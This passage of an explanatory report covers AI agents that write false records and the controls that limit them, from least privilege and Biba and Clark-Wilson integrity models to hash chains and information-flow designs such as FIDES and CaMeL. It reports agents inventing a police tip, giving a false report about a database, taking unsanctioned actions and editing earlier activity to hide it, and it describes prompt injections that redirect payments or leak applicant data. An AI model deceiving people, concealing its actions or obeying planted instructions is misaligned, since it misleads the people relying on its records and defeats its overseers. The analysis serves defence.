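Unlike the false identities, the tip gives no sign that the agent was trying to get anyone to act. The agent did ask the police to get in touch, but people usually write that on such forms. The simplest explanation is that the model had to complete some task on the page, found a form there, and filled it in with the usual sort of text. Even if a detective had spent a week looking for the man in the tip, a definition that required intent would probably have excluded the case.

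The instructions listed kinds of action the agent should avoid, including "destructive" ones, and an invented sighting in a murder case arguably counts as destructive. They did not include a rule against making things up. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented this tip, but it would also have prevented a great many harmless tasks.

### What two cases say about frequency

Both incidents show that an agent can give false information to people with power without anybody asking it to. The Philadelphia tip is more worrying for ordinary businesses because a commercial model produced it during the routine task of filling in a form. Neither incident shows how often this happens.

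According to AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. The rate would also apply only to this model attempting this task with its filters off.

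The tip is one known false submission. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many forms the model had submitted and how many contained something it had invented.

Larger searches have a different weakness, which is that they can miss problems they were not designed to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records of its models at work. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found four break-ins to outside systems and nothing else as serious. When Anthropic published this on 9 September, the false tip was more than seven weeks old and the company did not yet know about it. Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in, so this does not mean the scan was badly done. But a clean result from a search for break-ins should not reassure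 anyone that agents have made no false statements.

Public reports are no better as a measure. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The review identified 698 credible incidents of scheming, which roughly means an AI system deceiving people in pursuit of some aim. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but not a rate for ordinary use. People are more likely to publish exchanges that shocked them, which raises the figure, though it also misses cases where people never realized that their agent had deceived them and so had nothing to publish.

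### Has anyone acted on an agent's false record?

As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case appears to clearly meet all four conditions. The demonstrations with Copilot and Gemini involved no known victims. Jason Lemkin believed Replit's false report about his database, but he was not using a permission the agent lacked. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog discusses one agent altering records and another coaching a human proxy, but these seem to be test scenarios.

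The closest candidate is an incident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question. According to press reports, the agent posted inaccurate advice, an employee followed it, and staff could briefly see data they were not authorised to see. If the reports are right, a person acted on an agent's false information, with serious results. It is unclear whether the agent could have made the same change itself; if it could, the first condition would not be met. The false information was also a reply to a question, not an entry in a business record.

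How much does the lack of a confirmed case prove? That depends on how likely such a case would be to come to light. Suppose *N* cases have occurred and each has the same independent chance *r* of being traced to an agent and made public. The chance that none has become known is:

P(none known) = (1 − *r*)^*N*

If *r* is 1%, the probability that every case would have stayed hidden is about 61% for 50 cases and about 5% for 300. On that assumption, the silence is decent evidence that there weren't several hundred cases, but almost no evidence that there weren't a few dozen.

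The 1% is a guess, and the real figure could well be lower. A company like the clerk's would have to trace the loss to its assistant and then be willing to tell the public that it had paid a thief.

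## What least privilege closes off and what it leaves open

Companies usually try to make an agent safer by reducing what it can do, following the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated this principle for ordinary software in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

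Both benefits apply in the payables office. An assistant that can't edit the supplier database can't put a wrong account number there, and if a wrong number appears there anyway, the company can start its investigation with the people and programs that can edit the database. But the assistant had no permission to pay anyone when the company lost £38,400, so taking away permissions can only be part of the solution.

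### Applying the rule in five steps

A company could apply least privilege to the payables assistant as follows.

1. List every function the assistant can call. The list may be longer than anyone expects. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems authorise an agent once per session and give it every tool that the connected servers offer.
2. Remove the functions it doesn't need, starting with those that can change something. The assistant has to look up suppliers but not edit them, so the company removes the edit function and also issues a credential that the database will not accept for edits.
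3. Restrict the remaining writing to named fields. "May write notes" becomes "may write in the remarks field of the invoice it is checking".
4. Issue a new credential for each invoice, which expires when the check is finished. A thief who steals it then has minutes to use it, not months. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also describes systems in which separate software holds the credential and the agent never has it.
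5. Apply the same limits to any agent that receives part of the task. If the assistant may only read supplier records, an agent working for it may only read them too.

Saltzer and Schroeder add that the default should be no access. If a vendor later adds a function to the lookup tool, the assistant can't use it until someone approves it. Mistakes under this default usually block something that ought to work, so people complain, whereas mistakes in a list of what is forbidden tend to let something through unnoticed.

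Naming the fields matters because a tool's name often gives an access check very little information. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the monthly rent payment. An attacker has also planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a check that approves tools by name has to allow both or neither.

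To measure the difference, the researchers tested access controls on thousands of calls that a task did not need and calculated what share each control would have allowed, weighted by potential harm. A list of approved tool names allowed 35.5% of this unneeded access, while a list that also fixed the exact details of each call allowed 0.2%. Five existing controls mostly allowed between about 8% and 30%. No company could match the 0.2% in practice, because the researchers wrote that list from the known correct answers.

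Agent systems often place no limits on the permissions one agent passes to another. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined four widely used systems for building or connecting agents. Three had no built-in limits and the fourth had partial ones. They built a broker, a program that issues a new credential at each handover, with the same permissions as the previous one or fewer. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked agent behind the broker could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one credential. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, and the 1.5 reflects only how small a task the simulation handed over. The principle is sound, but it only stops permissions from growing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may have chosen the original permissions and may have granted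 too many.

### Whose permissions an agent should use

An assistant may work for several people with different permissions. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to see suppliers' bank details asks the assistant for them. If the assistant has access to the details and answers, the trainee has bypassed the restriction. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. They class this as a confused deputy and conclude that the agent should act with the user's permissions, not its own.

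That works for the trainee but not for the clerk, because an assistant with all her permissions could pay £50,000. A safer rule gives the agent only the permissions that both of them hold. If *A* is the set of the agent's permissions and *U* the set of the user's, the agent may use

*A* ∩ *U*

where ∩ means "in both sets". When it works for the clerk, the assistant can read bank details but can't pay, because it has no payment permission of its own. When it works for the trainee, it can't read the bank details either.

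Businesses have begun to ask for rules like this. Kahn (2025), in *ServiceNow's president says acquiring identity and access management platform Veza will help*, reports an example from Amit Zavery, the president of ServiceNow. An agent might read salaries for a senior manager but only basic benefits data for a junior employee, and it might need write access to the database only when working for someone in human resources. The example is fair, though Zavery had a reason to stress the need because ServiceNow was buying a company that sells software for such rules.

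The database can apply the rule only if it knows who both parties are. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often impersonate their users, so an outside service can't tell the two apart. It recommends a token that names both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. Such a token would also improve the logs, but it would not have affected the £38,400 payment, which the clerk made herself with a permission she was supposed to have.

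### The payables office before and after

Suppose the company lists the assistant's functions and finds more than it thought it had granted. It then applies all five steps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: supplier records | Read and edit | Read only, for the supplier on the current invoice |
| Assistant: notes | Write in any notes field | Write in the remarks field of the current invoice |
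| Assistant: requests to the finance agent | Any request | Requests to read |
| Assistant: memory | Keeps its notes indefinitely | Loses its notes after each invoice |
| Assistant: credential | Permanent | Expires after each invoice |
| Assistant: payments | None | None |
| Clerk: payments | Up to £50,000 | Up to £50,000 |

Least privilege closes two of the five routes by which an agent can change what people read outright. The assistant can no longer edit the supplier database through a forgotten function, and it can't get the finance agent to do so either. Least privilege can also close the memory route, but then the assistant can no longer retrieve what the manager told it last week. A company that needs it to remember will have to leave that route open.

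The assistant can still write in the remarks field because that is its job. The narrower permission only keeps a false remark from spreading to other records. Even if the company gave it read-only access, the assistant could still give the clerk a misleading summary.

Research on prompt injection shows the same limit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add an action or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent follows its plan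 correctly and emails a chief executive a summary containing an attacker's text. In both examples, the agent stays within its permissions, but the person who reads the email may have far more power than the agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged a related gap in their approach. They concentrated on direct access to information and called this perhaps the chief defect of their method, because they saw no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently. They had in mind someone who may not see certain figures but can ask a database for their average. In the payables office, the same problem applies to writing, since an agent can cause changes it may not make itself through the people who act on its records.

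### Tracing who reads what an agent writes

A reviewer who looked only at the assistant's permissions would approve the "after" column. But as Dykstra observes, a failure can comply with every permission and still violate what the organisation intended, for instance when a person rubber-stamps an action that an agent has presented as urgent. A permission review should therefore also cover who reads each thing the agent can write or report, and what those readers may do. A reviewer could trace this in six steps:

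1. List everything the agent can write or report, including summaries, answers to questions and its own saved notes.
2. For each item, list the people and agents who read it, including anyone who gets a copy.
3. For each reader, list the actions that the reader may take and the agent may not.
4. Work out which of those actions a false entry could cause, and what the reader would check first.
5. If the reader then writes something that others rely on, repeat steps 2 to 4 for that. Stop when no new readers appear.
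6. Compare the worst result with what the company would let the agent do by itself. If the company would never allow it, something other than the agent's word has to stand between the entry and the action.

The table applies this to the remarks field, assuming that three employees read it.

| Reader | What the reader may do | A false remark that could cause it | What the reader checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
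| Clerk | Pay up to £50,000 | The supplier has confirmed its new account | Nothing, if the remark satisfies her |
| Finance manager | Approve larger invoices | The goods have arrived | The delivery note |
| Purchasing officer | Suspend a supplier | The supplier has billed twice for one order | Both invoices |

The clerk's row needs attention first because the remark is the only support for the payment. Step 5 makes the problem worse because the false number may then reach the supplier database, where other clerks would rely on it.

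On paper, the assistant has no power over payments. But the trace shows that each of its remarks could affect a payment of up to £50,000, or £3 million a day if the clerk handles 60 invoices. That is a worst case, because most invoices are much smaller and she would not believe every remark. Still, the company is relying on her judgement to prevent wrong payments up to that amount.

The company could limit the assistant to a few fixed remarks, such as "account number differs from the one on file". "Supplier has confirmed" would not be among them, because only a person who has spoken to the supplier should be able to enter it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar restriction in a search for invoices, where a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't pass on any other message.

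Tracing every field in a large company would take far too long. A reviewer can instead work backwards, starting with the people who can pay, delete or approve things and listing what they read before they do so. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a related design-stage analysis of how several agents' permissions might combine, meant to find combinations that need an approval step or fewer privileges. For the payables office, the analysis would have to include the clerk as well as the agents.

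### A framework that tracks where information came from

Some newer controls take account of the information behind an action as well as the agent's permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* proposes one such system, SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets access rules that individual programs cannot override.

SEAgent relies on labels. Each tool has five, which describe:

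- what it acts on: local data, an outside system or a physical device
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive its effects are: low, moderate or high
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether its output is general or personal

Agents have a trust label, and databases have trust and privacy labels. In the tests, a language model proposed labels and people corrected them.

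As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. When an agent tries to call a tool, SEAgent compares the path leading to that call with its rules, starting with the most specific. The first matching rule determines whether SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule, for example, blocks any write of moderate or high sensitivity that follows from unfiltered outside information. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, so a danger that nobody wrote a rule for will get through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the opposite default.

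The researchers tested SEAgent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. In InjecAgent, the attacks that planted instructions in a database the agent consulted succeeded about 50% to 80% of the time without protection and never against SEAgent. The evidence is thinner for agents that manipulate other agents, because the researchers had no large test set for this. They instead worked through a case in which SEAgent stops an untrusted browser agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door.

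These results depend on correct labels. In one set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would give an attacker a way to plant text. Accuracy also fell from 74% to 50% on tasks needing two tools in a version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, although it rose on the other tasks.

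In this framework, people only send requests to agents and answer SEAgent's permission prompts. SEAgent's rules can describe paths between agents, tools and databases but not people, so no rule can refer to the clerk or her permission to pay. The paper also assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to, which leaves out the assistant that confuses two suppliers.

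Whether SEAgent would stop the false remark therefore depends on the sensitivity label that the company gives to adding a remark. The invoice is unfiltered outside information, and adding a remark is a write. If the company labels that write low sensitivity, which seems natural for a note, SEAgent allows it. If the company labels it moderate, the rule above blocks every remark, because the assistant always reads an invoice before writing one. It would be better to set the label according to what the readers of a remark may do, and to have SEAgent ask a person about remarks that mention bank accounts. This is possible because SEAgent's rules can search the text of a call, but the person would still need a way to find out whether the remark was true.

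The harm scale used by Sharma and colleagues has a similar limitation. It gives an unneeded read or draft a weight of 1 and an irreversible action involving money or an outsider a weight of 27. A false remark would probably count as 1, because anyone can correct it later. The payment it leads to would count as 27 if the agent made it, but in this case the clerk makes the payment.

### What six national cyber agencies recommend

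The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies call strict adherence to least privilege critical for agents. Their guidance of May 2026 is not legally binding, but it is specific. It tells organisations to:

- give each agent the minimum privileges its task needs, with the narrowest possible scope
- replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is done, and issue those for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them
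- check authorisation at every request, not just when the agent starts up
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, or from passing them on without an expiry time and a record of who granted them
- separate the roles of planning, reading and acting
- let designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action

The advice to check every request comes with the example of a customer support agent that saves its authorisation decisions at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

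The payables assistant could comply with everything on this list and still write the false remark. The agencies recognise that reliance on an agent can be dangerous: in their procurement example, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output without question. But their advice on privileges does not tell organisations to find out who relies on what an agent writes. The closest recommendations, which come under other headings, are to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources and to require human approval before high-impact "actions or outputs". To follow the second, a company would have to know which outputs are high-impact, and it could find out by tracing who reads them.

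### The cost in usefulness

Many managers would object that an agent with such narrow permissions is hardly worth having. Companies buy agents partly to handle work that nobody has planned in detail, and any restriction may block something the agent needs. Surapani and colleagues accept that much of an agent's value lies in its flexibility, and say this tempts developers to grant broad access from the start.

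The tests by Sharma and colleagues give the objection some support. One control, AC4A, cut the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 85.6% to 50.5%, a drop few offices would accept. But another control, Progent, left about as much unneeded access open as AC4A, and the agent completed 87.6% of tasks with or without it. Tight permissions can therefore keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks, but how often this happens depends a good deal on the control's design.

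A company can also separate drafting from executing. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting agents carry out low-risk reads with narrow credentials, while a person approves each payment, deletion or other high-risk action. The payables assistant could fill in the whole payment form and leave the clerk to submit it. If she spends most of her time preparing payments, the company keeps most of the benefit without letting the assistant pay anyone.

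This is a good answer to the objection about usefulness, but it is weak protection against indirect escalation by itself, because the company lost £38,400 under this kind of arrangement. The separation protects the company only if she has information besides the draft to rely on, or if the assistant can't supply the most dangerous details.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a technique that could help with those details. The model that plans the work never sees certain values, such as an email address taken from an untrusted message. It uses placeholders instead, and ordinary software inserts the real values when the action takes place. In a payment form based on this technique, the assistant would name the supplier, and the payment system would take the account number from the supplier database. A false remark could then no longer send money to a new account unless someone first changed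 the number in the database.

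## How record-integrity designs limit and expose changes

If the payment system takes account numbers only from the supplier database, the company's money is as safe as that database. Permissions control who may edit the database, and record-integrity designs also control what information may influence an edit, what procedure must carry it out and what evidence it leaves. The main designs date from the 1970s and 1980s, and recent designs for AI agents reuse many of their ideas.

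### Biba's rules on reading and writing

In the 1970s, research on computer security for the US military was mostly about secrecy, meaning who may see information. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the Air Force, addressed who may change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs can harmlessly read it, but a false entry could disrupt military logistics in an emergency.

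His model gives an integrity level to every record and to every person or program that uses records. Writing *i*(*x*) for the level of *x*, the strict version has three rules:

1. A person or program *A* may read a record *R* only if *i*(*A*) ≤ *i*(*R*).
2. *A* may write to *R* only if *i*(*R*) ≤ *i*(*A*).
3. *A* may call on another program *B* only if *i*(*B*) ≤ *i*(*A*).

The rule on writing keeps unreliable programs from altering important records. The rule on reading deals with a less direct danger, that a reliable program will pick up bad information and copy it somewhere important. Together they stop information from rising. If *A* reads record *R*₁ and then writes to *R*₂, the rules require

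*i*(*R*₂) ≤ *i*(*A*) ≤ *i*(*R*₁)

and the same holds however many people and programs pass the information along.

In the payables office, level 0 would cover anything from outside, such as emails and invoices. Level 1 would cover the supplier database, the clerk and the payments she makes. The assistant reads email, so it can be no higher than level 0. It therefore can't write to the supplier database or ask a level-1 finance agent to do so. A thief's email could take over the assistant completely without changing any supplier's account number.

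The same rules would also stop the office from working. The clerk is at level 1, so she is not allowed to read anything at level 0, including the assistant's remarks and the invoices she is supposed to pay.

Biba also described looser versions. Under his ring policy, people and programs may read anything but write only at their own level or below, and they must judge for themselves what they read. The payables office already works roughly this way, and the clerk still paid the thief. Under his low-water mark policy, reading low-level information lowers the reader's own level. The clerk would lose the power to pay as soon as she opened the first invoice of the day, with "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject", according to MITRE's report. This makes the policy impractical for a clerk, but it is more workable for an agent because a company can start a fresh session for each invoice.

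A practical system therefore needs an explicit step that marks a particular piece of information as trusted after a check. Researchers often call this endorsement. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on tracking the sources behind an agent's actions, argues that whatever performs this step must sit outside the language model and resist manipulation. It suggests granting the power to endorse information only for specific values. In the payables office, an employee could then endorse one new account number for one supplier, but not the rest of the email that mentioned it.

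Endorsement does not solve every problem with levels. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on Biba's model, points out that a program can introduce bad information without having read any, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. An assistant that had read only the supplier database could still invent a phone call. To guard against this, the company would have to give the assistant a low level because the assistant itself is unreliable, even if everything it reads is sound.

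### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, proposed a model based on how businesses already protect their books. It has five main parts:

- Constrained data are the records that the company protects, such as the supplier database and the payments ledger.
- Unconstrained data are everything else, including invoices, emails and the assistant's remarks.
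- Transformation procedures are approved programs, and nobody can change constrained data except by running one.
- Verification procedures check that the constrained data are in a valid state.
- Separation of duty means that no one person can complete a sensitive process alone.

An access rule in this model names a person, a procedure and the data together. For example, the clerk may run the "pay invoice" procedure on the payments ledger but has no general right to write in the ledger. The model also fills the gap in Biba's strict rules by letting a procedure take unconstrained data as input, provided that it either turns the input into valid constrained data or rejects it.

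Suppose the supplier's account on file ends in 2650 and the thief's invoice asks for payment to one ending in 8093. A change of bank details would go through these steps:

1. The invoice arrives. It is unconstrained data, and so is anything the assistant writes about it.
2. The assistant fills in a change proposal with the supplier's name, both account numbers and a link to the invoice. The proposal waits in a queue, and the supplier database still contains 2650.
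3. A purchasing officer checks with the supplier and records the result under her own name. The assistant has no right to run the procedure that records a confirmation.
4. A finance manager approves the change, which starts the transformation procedure. The procedure tests that the new number has a valid format, that the old one still matches the database, that a confirmation exists and that the officer and the manager are different people. If any test fails, it rejects the proposal and changes nothing.
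5. If every test succeeds, the procedure saves 8093 as a new version of the record. It also adds an entry to a log, with both names, the time and a link to the proposal.
6. Overnight, a verification procedure checks that every account number in the database has a log entry with two names.

The clerk's payment procedure would keep using 2650 until the fifth step. If she paid the thief's invoice before then, the £38,400 would go to the real supplier, which would probably ask what it was for.

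This design would have stopped the original loss, but it depends heavily on the third step. If the purchasing officer records a confirmation because the assistant's proposal says there has been one, and the manager approves because the officer has confirmed it, both sign-offs depend on the same false statement. The procedure still records two sign-offs and can't detect that they share a source.

Verification has a similar weakness. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson treat a company's data as a model of some part of the business, which people can check against the real thing, for example by counting the stock in the warehouse and comparing it with the stock list. The overnight check in the payables office compares the database only with the company's own log. Nobody compares the records with the real world until the supplier complains that it hasn't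 been paid, which could be weeks later.

### Versions and signatures

A company also needs to be able to see what a record said in the past. In a versioned record, each edit creates a new version and the system keeps the old ones. An append-only record is stricter because nobody can change or delete an entry. If the assistant attaches a remark to the wrong invoice, it has to add a correction, and both stay visible.

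With an append-only history, an investigator looking into a loss like the one in the payables office could see exactly what was on the clerk's screen when she paid. The history would also expose an agent's attempts to hide what it had done. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after someone challenged its code. A maintainer with an append-only history could have compared the edited text with the original.

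A digital signature shows who approved a record. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and can share a matching public key with anyone. Software combines the private key with the record's exact text to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that text and that it has not changed since.

A signature identifies the person who signed an entry only if no one else can use their key. If the assistant works through the clerk's account and can sign with her key, its remarks will carry her signature. Each agent therefore needs its own key. A signature on one entry also doesn't verify the entries around it, so if someone deletes a signed remark from an ordinary database, the remaining signatures are still valid.

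### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain can reveal deletions and edits. It uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a different text with the same hash. Software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash also depends on all earlier entries.

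A toy version is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the log records the approved accounts of three suppliers, ending in 4417, 2650 and 7138. For each entry, multiply the previous hash by 7 (starting from 0), add the four digits, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

- Entry 1: 7 × 0 + 4417 = 4417, which leaves 429.
- Entry 2: 7 × 429 + 2650 = 5653, which leaves 668.
- Entry 3: 7 × 668 + 7138 = 11,814, which leaves 847.

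Now someone with access to the log changes 2650 to the thief's 8093. The table shows what the hashes should be before and after.

| Entry | Account ending in | Hash before the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4417 | 429 | 429 |
| 2 | 2650, changed to 8093 | 668 | 129 |
| 3 | 7138 | 847 | 65 |

If the intruder changes only the account number, a checker who recalculates the second hash gets 129, but the log contains 668. If the intruder also replaces 668 with 129, the second entry passes but the third fails, because its hash should now be 65 and the log contains 847. Either way, the checker learns that something is wrong and roughly where.

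An intruder who can rewrite the whole log will also replace 847 with 65. The hashes then all agree, and the chain alone doesn't reveal the edit. A copy of the original final hash, 847, would expose it. So the company has to keep that copy out of reach of the assistant and anyone else who can write to the log, such as on a server that rejects their credentials, with the auditors, or on a printed sheet in a safe.

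The outside copy also shows when an intruder has removed the last entry. The first two entries form a valid chain without the third, so only someone who knows that the latest hash should be 847 will notice that the chain ends at 668.

An agent with full access to the log could also exploit the time between copies of the hash. If the company copies the hash every midnight, the agent could write a false remark at ten in the morning, see the clerk rely on it at eleven and replace it at noon. The midnight copy would cover only the replacement. For remarks that can affect payments, the company would do better to send each new hash to the outside server immediately.

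The toy function has only 997 possible results, and changing 2650 to 3647 would leave every hash unchanged. Real systems use far stronger functions, such as the common standard SHA-256. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and there is no known practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. Real chains also hash the whole entry, including the name and the time.

### A false invoice with a valid signature

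All these tools protect an entry after someone has made it. None of them can establish that it was true in the first place.

Suppose a thief breaks into the supplier's billing system and issues an invoice for £38,400 with the account ending in 8093. The system signs it with the supplier's own key, as it signs every invoice. The payables office receives it, stores it in an append-only archive, adds its hash to the chain and sends the latest hash to an outside server. A month later, an auditor checks everything:

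| Question | How the auditor checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the invoice since it arrived? | Recalculates the hashes and compares the last one with the outside copy | No |
| Whose key signed it? | Uses the supplier's public key | The supplier's |
| Has anyone removed an earlier version? | Reads the append-only archive | No |
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | None of these tools can tell | Unknown |

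The answers are all correct, but the company has still paid a thief. The same would happen if the assistant signed a false remark with its own key, because the signature would confirm the remark's source, which nobody had doubted, without showing that the remark was true.

MITRE acknowledges this limit in its report. It compares a system that has integrity to a person with integrity, who behaves consistently by some standard, and adds that this implies nothing about the quality of the standard. Dykstra describes how attackers can exploit the gap between evidence and "the claims it is taken to support". A valid signature is good evidence about which key signed an invoice. But a clerk who sees "signature valid" beside an account number may easily take it as evidence about the account, in which case the signature would make a false record more convincing.

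The tools are still useful because they rule out later tampering, so an investigator can focus on how the false number got in. They also deter employees and outsiders who don't want to leave permanent evidence, though there is less reason to expect them to deter an agent that writes a false remark by mistake.

### Labels that follow data through an agent

Information-flow control applies Biba's idea inside an agent. Software labels each piece of data by its source, carries the label along as the agent uses the data, and checks it before the agent acts. The usual starting points are two designs from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL.

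*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES. In its simplest form, FIDES labels each piece of data trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from several pieces is trusted only if all of them were. The model that plans the work would become untrusted as soon as it read an invoice, just as the clerk would under the low-water mark policy. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner behind placeholders. To get information from the text, the planner can query a second, quarantined model that can read it but has no tools. Before any action that matters, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the choice to take it.

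The policy can set different rules for different parts of an action. For example, when the agent sends a message, the company can require a trusted recipient but still allow untrusted text in the body.

The researchers tested FIDES on the AgentDojo tasks. With GPT-4o, an unprotected agent followed 152 planted instructions, and FIDES with its checks followed none. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

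| Type of task | Unprotected agent | Same agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the performance lost to the checks in every area except travel, but the loss in banking is still severe. Costa and colleagues explain that many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. A payables assistant that handled payments would do such tasks routinely. A more capable model, o1, did better with FIDES in their tests, and current models would probably do better still, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

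The result of zero successful attacks excludes three that the benchmark recorded against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers discounted them after inspecting the cases by hand. Across all the agents they tested, one of their reasons for discounting a case was that the attack changed some text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything secret. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a false remark on an invoice is this kind of change. They accept that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and suggest a stricter policy where that matters.

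### Two successors from 2026

CaMeL also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before the agent reads anything. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that CaMeL's policies specify which tool calls and information flows are allowed, so security does not depend on the model's ability to resist bad instructions.

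In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In one test, a main agent had to get information on job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The main and database agents treated it as untrusted data and ignored it. But the main agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests from the main agent as coming from its user. The notification agent obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

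Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might well have worked on GPT-5.5.

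On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85. Most of the loss therefore comes from committing to a plan in advance, and stronger models lose less because they make better plans.

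One kind of failure in these tests needed no attacker. An agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The requesting agent was following a fixed program and could carry on without noticing. The equivalent in the payables office would be answering a question about one supplier with an email from another. Every label would still be correct, because the email did come from the company's inbox.

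The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs, identified a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a program sets "needs a call" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a new account. If the email doesn't mention one, the "no" can keep its trusted label, even though the sender determined the answer by not mentioning an account.

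*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES to involve people less often. Its system, PRUDENTIA, gives the agent the labels and policies to use when planning. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

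Fewer interruptions are welcome, but each endorsement now matters more. If the clerk endorses an email that contains a false account number, the software will treat that number as trusted from then on. The security results assume that people would review and stop any action that came from a planted instruction. In the experiments on human reviewers, people approved between about a quarter and two-thirds of the bad requests. *Causality Laundering* would suggest endorsing only the account number, which is a narrower decision and probably easier to get right.

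### Whether the label reaches the clerk

In all these designs, software uses the labels to decide whether an agent may act. The clerk makes the payment herself, so a label can help her only if it reaches her screen or her payment system.

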